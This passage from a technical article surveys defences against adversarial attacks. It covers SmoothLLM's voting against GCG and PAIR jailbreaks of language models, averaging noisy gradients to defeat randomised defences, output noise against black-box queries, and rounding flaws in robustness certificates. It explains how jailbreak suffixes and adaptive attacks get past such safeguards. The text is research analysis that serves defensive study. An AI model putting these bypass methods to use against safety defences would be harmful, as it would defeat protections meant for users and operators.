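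Voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely. Suppose an attack succeeds on each of ten copies independently with a probability of 20%. It needs at least six successes to win the vote, which happens only 0.6% of the time. If the probability is 80% instead, the attack wins the vote 97% of the time.

GCG's suffixes were fragile enough for the vote to work. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests for Vicuna and about half of those for Llama 2. With more than six copies and swapped characters, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. Robey and colleagues also tested it with only two copies and q = 10%:

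| Model | No defence | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

With two copies, an attack counts as successful only if both answers are harmful. So for Vicuna, at least 13.9% of single copies with swapped characters must have produced an answer that the judge classified as harmful. Yet when Robey and colleagues altered 10% of the characters in the suffix alone, the success rate of single prompts fell below 1% for at least one kind of change. The judge may explain part of this gap. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts often led the model to reply that the question was a series of unrelated words, and that several judges classify this reply as a successful attack.

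The defence requires N answers per request and reduces accuracy. With 20 copies and q = 5%, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. A filter that rejects improbable text also reduced GCG's success rate to near zero, without adding randomness, because GCG's suffixes look like gibberish.

Attacks in ordinary language are harder to disrupt. In PAIR, a second language model writes and revises persuasive prompts. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

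SmoothLLM also has a guarantee, but it depends on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. Their average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With q = 5%, the defence swaps eight characters. If k = 2, a single copy defeats the attack about 99% of the time, because at least two of the eight swaps almost always land in the suffix. If k = 8, all eight must land there, and the probability is below 1%. (Both figures come from the paper's formula but do not appear in the paper.) The guarantee therefore depends heavily on k, and an attacker can look for a suffix with a large k. Cohen and colleagues need no such assumption, because they calculate their radius from the votes for the image itself.

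Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, so they built a similar defence that has one, optimised suffixes against it with GCG, and then tried them on SmoothLLM. The suffixes worked no better than those optimised without any defence in mind. This is some evidence of robustness, but it comes from the inventors of the defence. The attack could also have failed because the substitute differs too much from SmoothLLM.

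Later methods try to reduce the loss of accuracy or the dependence on a judge. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random character changes with changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, and trains a small network to choose among them. It reports the best balance of robustness and ordinary performance among the defences it compares, on three models and three attacks. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and combines the results token by token as the model writes. It notes that most smoothing defences for text generation need a second language model to judge or paraphrase, which takes a lot of computation and gives attackers another possible target. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents SmoothLLM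 again with the original evidence that suffixes are fragile, so it isn't an independent test.

None of this shows that rounding differences break GCG's suffixes. Changing even one character usually changes the tokens, and a different token can shift the logits far more than a different reduction order does.

### Averaging over the noise

Adding noise when the model is run can make an attack fail because the gradients become too unreliable to guide the search, even though inputs that would fool the model still exist. Suppose the true derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel is 0.02, and the defence adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each gradient. A single gradient then has the correct sign only 54% of the time, which is little better than chance.

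An attacker or evaluator can compute n gradients and average them, which divides the standard deviation of the error by √n. With 100 gradients, the standard deviation falls to 0.02 and the sign is correct 84% of the time. With 400, the sign is correct 98% of the time. Using 400 gradients takes 400 times as much computation, but the defence no longer hides the direction. This technique, known as expectation over transformation, in effect minimises the average loss over the random choices the defence might make.

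According to *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified random gradients as one of three ways a defence can conceal a weakness in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Athalye and colleagues then used averaging to bypass two such defences, one that randomly removed parts of the network's internal signals and one that randomly rescaled the input image. Aithal and Li (2021) write in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* that expectation over transformation defeated almost all defences based on concealed gradients soon after publication.

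Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to sample the noise. Arous and colleagues attacked defences that add noise to the first layer when the model is in use. Their formula for the spread of noise gives the gradient of the expected loss directly. In a test on MNIST with σ = 0.6, the noisy model was almost as vulnerable to a single gradient step as an unprotected one. An attack with many small steps would presumably do at least as well.

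### Noise in the reported scores

Many attackers have no access to the weights. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs to the model and look at its outputs, whereas a *white-box* attacker can compute gradients. To estimate the derivative of the loss L for pixel i, a black-box attacker can change the pixel by a small h in each direction and calculate

(L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)) / 2h,

where e_i stands for a change to pixel i alone. The division by 2h makes this estimate very sensitive to noise. If h is 0.0001 and each loss has an independent error of 0.001, the error in the derivative is about 7.

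Khan and colleagues exploit this by adding normal noise to the class probabilities that the model reports. They tested an attack designed to need few queries on 100 ImageNet pictures:

| Variance of the noise | Standard deviation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.0576 | 0.24 | 1% |

The noise that gives the lowest attack success rate would also make the model much less accurate. With independent noise of 0.24 on 1,000 class probabilities, the largest of the 999 errors on the wrong classes would average about 0.78. Even a picture whose correct class has a probability of 0.9 would then get the wrong label roughly a third of the time. These figures are calculated from the noise level and are not results from the paper. Khan and colleagues report unchanged accuracy at a variance of 0.0001, where this attack still succeeded 73%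 of the time.

Attackers were also allowed to average up to 100 noisy outputs. White-box attackers defeated the defence this way, though they could also run the model without the noise. Black-box attackers gained nothing from averaging, even with twice as many search steps.

Aithal and Li reached a similar conclusion with more attacks. The table shows some of the attacks' success rates for different standard deviations of the noise.

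| Attack | Dataset | No noise | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | CIFAR-10 | 97.00% | 20.67% | 11.67% | 10.00% |
| SimBA-pixel | CIFAR-10 | 96.31% | 96.29% | 43.5% | 12.16% |
| NES | ImageNet | 100% | 80% | 20% | 2% |
| Sign-OPT | ImageNet | 100% | 60% | 30% | 0% |

Noise of one millionth nearly stopped ZOO but had no effect on SimBA-pixel, although both attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers. The effect of such noise mainly reflects how an attack searches. The results also depend on the setup. The query-limited attack in Khan and colleagues' experiment estimates gradients by the same method as NES, yet it succeeded 73% of the time with noise of 0.01, compared with 2% for NES here.

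Aithal and Li argue that black-box attackers can't realistically average the noise away. On their CIFAR-10 model, the two queries behind a gradient estimate changed the target's probability by 0.0002 on average. With noise of 0.01, an attacker would have to repeat each query about

2 × 0.01² / 0.0002² = 5,000

times to make the noise in the difference as small as the difference itself. On ImageNet, where the average change was 0.00000005, the same calculation gives 80 billion repeats. (It assumes that the attacker averages the probabilities before taking logarithms, and that the service reports negative values as they are. Aithal and Li replace negative values with positive ones, which makes averaging less effective.) The median change on CIFAR-10 was only 0.00000003, so many steps would need far more repeats than the average suggests.

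Output noise can therefore greatly increase the number of queries a black-box search needs, but it barely changes the model's decisions. In their experiments with attacks that read the probabilities, Aithal and Li adjusted the noise so that the most probable class never changed. Images that fooled the model before still fool it, and an attacker who finds one by searching on a different model can use it immediately. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't address such transfer attacks.

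### Certificates against adaptive attacks

A valid smoothing certificate doesn't have this weakness, because it rules out every adversarial image within the radius, however an attacker searches for one. Averaging gives the attacker no advantage, since g is already defined by f's average behavior over the noise. The theorem places no conditions on f, which may even be random, so run-to-run variation in f doesn't invalidate the certificate as long as the variation has the same distribution during certification and use.

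If a model adds noise once and returns the resulting class, an attack that works on 30% of draws has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, so the same attack would almost always fail.

Small differences between implementations also have little effect on smoothing. If a second implementation of f classifies 0.1% of the noisy copies differently, then in the worst case p_A falls from 0.9 to 0.899, p_B rises from 0.1 to 0.101, and the certified radius falls from 0.641 to 0.638. The second implementation still needs its own count of votes, because a function difference could affect many more copies.

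### Certificates and rounding

Proofs of robustness normally assume real-number arithmetic, but programs calculate the certificates in floating-point arithmetic. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin and colleagues look for images that break a certificate because of this difference. They first find the direction in which the decision boundary is closest and move the image that way by the certified radius. They then try many neighbouring floating-point values for each pixel, looking for an image within the radius that the model classifies differently. Unlike Jia and Rinard, they attack the certificates of unaltered test images.

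The length of the change is also computed with rounding, so they use two tests. The weak test accepts the length that ordinary software computes. The strong test uses an upper bound on the true length, so a success proves that the certificate was wrong. For linear classifiers and complete neural-network proofs, the success rate should be zero on both tests.

| Certificate | Weak test | Strong test |
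|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN, a verifier for neural networks | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Mixed-integer verifier, ordinary network | 15.83% | Not tested |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.05–21.11% | Not tested |

The rate for random linear classifiers levels off at about 50% because a program rounds the radius up about as often as down. For MNIST, the large gap between the two tests suggests that most successes in the weak test relied on rounding in the measured length or were too close to judge.

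These violations are usually tiny. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful change had a length of 333.6087764918924. Jin and colleagues argue that subtracting a small fixed safety margin from every radius would not always be enough, and they construct linear classifiers whose radius is wrong by as much as 1,000. The inputs and weights in that example are so extreme that the radius is at least 3 × 10¹⁶, so the relative error is still only about 3 parts in 10¹⁴. A margin proportional to the radius would be more sensible than a fixed one, although it would need its own proof.

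The results for randomised smoothing are harder to interpret because sampling errors may account for some of the attack's successes. Jin and colleagues tested a small network on the MNIST digits 0 and 1. With σ = 7, their attack succeeded on 21.11% of certified images when the vote used 100 noisy copies, but on only 4.79% when it used 10,000. Using more copies reduces sampling errors but shouldn't reduce rounding errors in the radius.

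Suppose each noisy copy of an attacked image has a 55% chance of being classified correctly. With 100 copies, the correct class gets fewer than half the votes about 13% of the time. The attack tries 1,000 neighbouring images, so at least one wrong result is almost certain, even though the certificate is correct. With 10,000 copies, a wrong majority would almost never occur at 55%, but it could still occur if the chance were closer to 50%. Cohen and colleagues' rule of abstaining when the vote is close would catch most such cases. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability that smoothing already allows, so their experiment doesn't show how many of these certificates failed because of rounding.

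Rounding could still undermine smoothing in principle, because computers can't draw exactly normal noise. Suppose a program draws noise only in multiples of 0.001. Adding this noise to a pixel of 0.5 always gives a multiple of 0.001, but adding it to a pixel of 0.5004 never does. A classifier that checked only for this difference could tell the two pixels apart every time, although the theorem, with σ = 0.5, implies that their votes should be almost identical. Real noise has much finer steps and real networks are unlikely to depend on them, but the theorem has to hold for every possible f, including this classifier.

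Jin and colleagues propose fixing this with rounded interval arithmetic. The program replaces each number with an interval certain to contain the true value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up after every operation. One third, for example, becomes an interval from 0.33…33 to 0.33…34. The program finally reports the lower end of the interval for the radius. With this method, the attack's success rate against random linear classifiers fell to zero in both tests.

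They prove that the repair works for any certificate built from operations with safe interval versions, but demonstrate it only for linear classifiers. In smoothing, the repair could prevent a program from rounding a radius up, but it wouldn't make the noise exactly normal. The program would still need either a proof for the noise it actually draws or a way of drawing noise that the existing proof covers.

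### Rounding as accidental noise

Ordinary rounding is too small to replace designed noise. Rounding pixel values between 0.5 and 1 to BF16 causes errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0011. If these errors were random and normal, and a classifier voted over many copies with p_A = 0.999 and p_B = 0.001, the smoothing formula would give a radius of about 0.0035. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, one step in a single value, has a size of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the certificate would not cover any change to the image.

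Rounding is also usually repeatable for a fixed implementation and batch, so a majority vote over repeated runs would not help. An attacker who can run that implementation can include its rounding errors in the search for adversarial inputs and keep only the inputs that work on it. Pizarro and colleagues' adversarial speech recordings worked in three number formats after they optimised the recordings for all three.

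Aithal and Li tested a repeatable error by rounding a classifier's outputs to 8, 4 or 2 bits. On CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on 97% of images with the original outputs and on 100% at all three lower precisions. They explain this by showing that errors which depend closely on the output disturb the estimated gradient much less than independent noise does. The high success rate is surprising because, if 8 bits divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal steps, each step is about 0.004, and most of the small changes that ZOO measures should disappear. Aithal and Li may have used finer steps for small probabilities, so the result may not hold for every kind of rounding.

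On a busy server, rounding can vary with the other requests in the batch, so it looks more like random noise. An optimised input that succeeds by only a thin margin may then fail on one attempt and work on the next. If it works in 30% of batches and the batches are independent, an evaluator who tries it once will probably record a failure, while an attacker who sends it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success.
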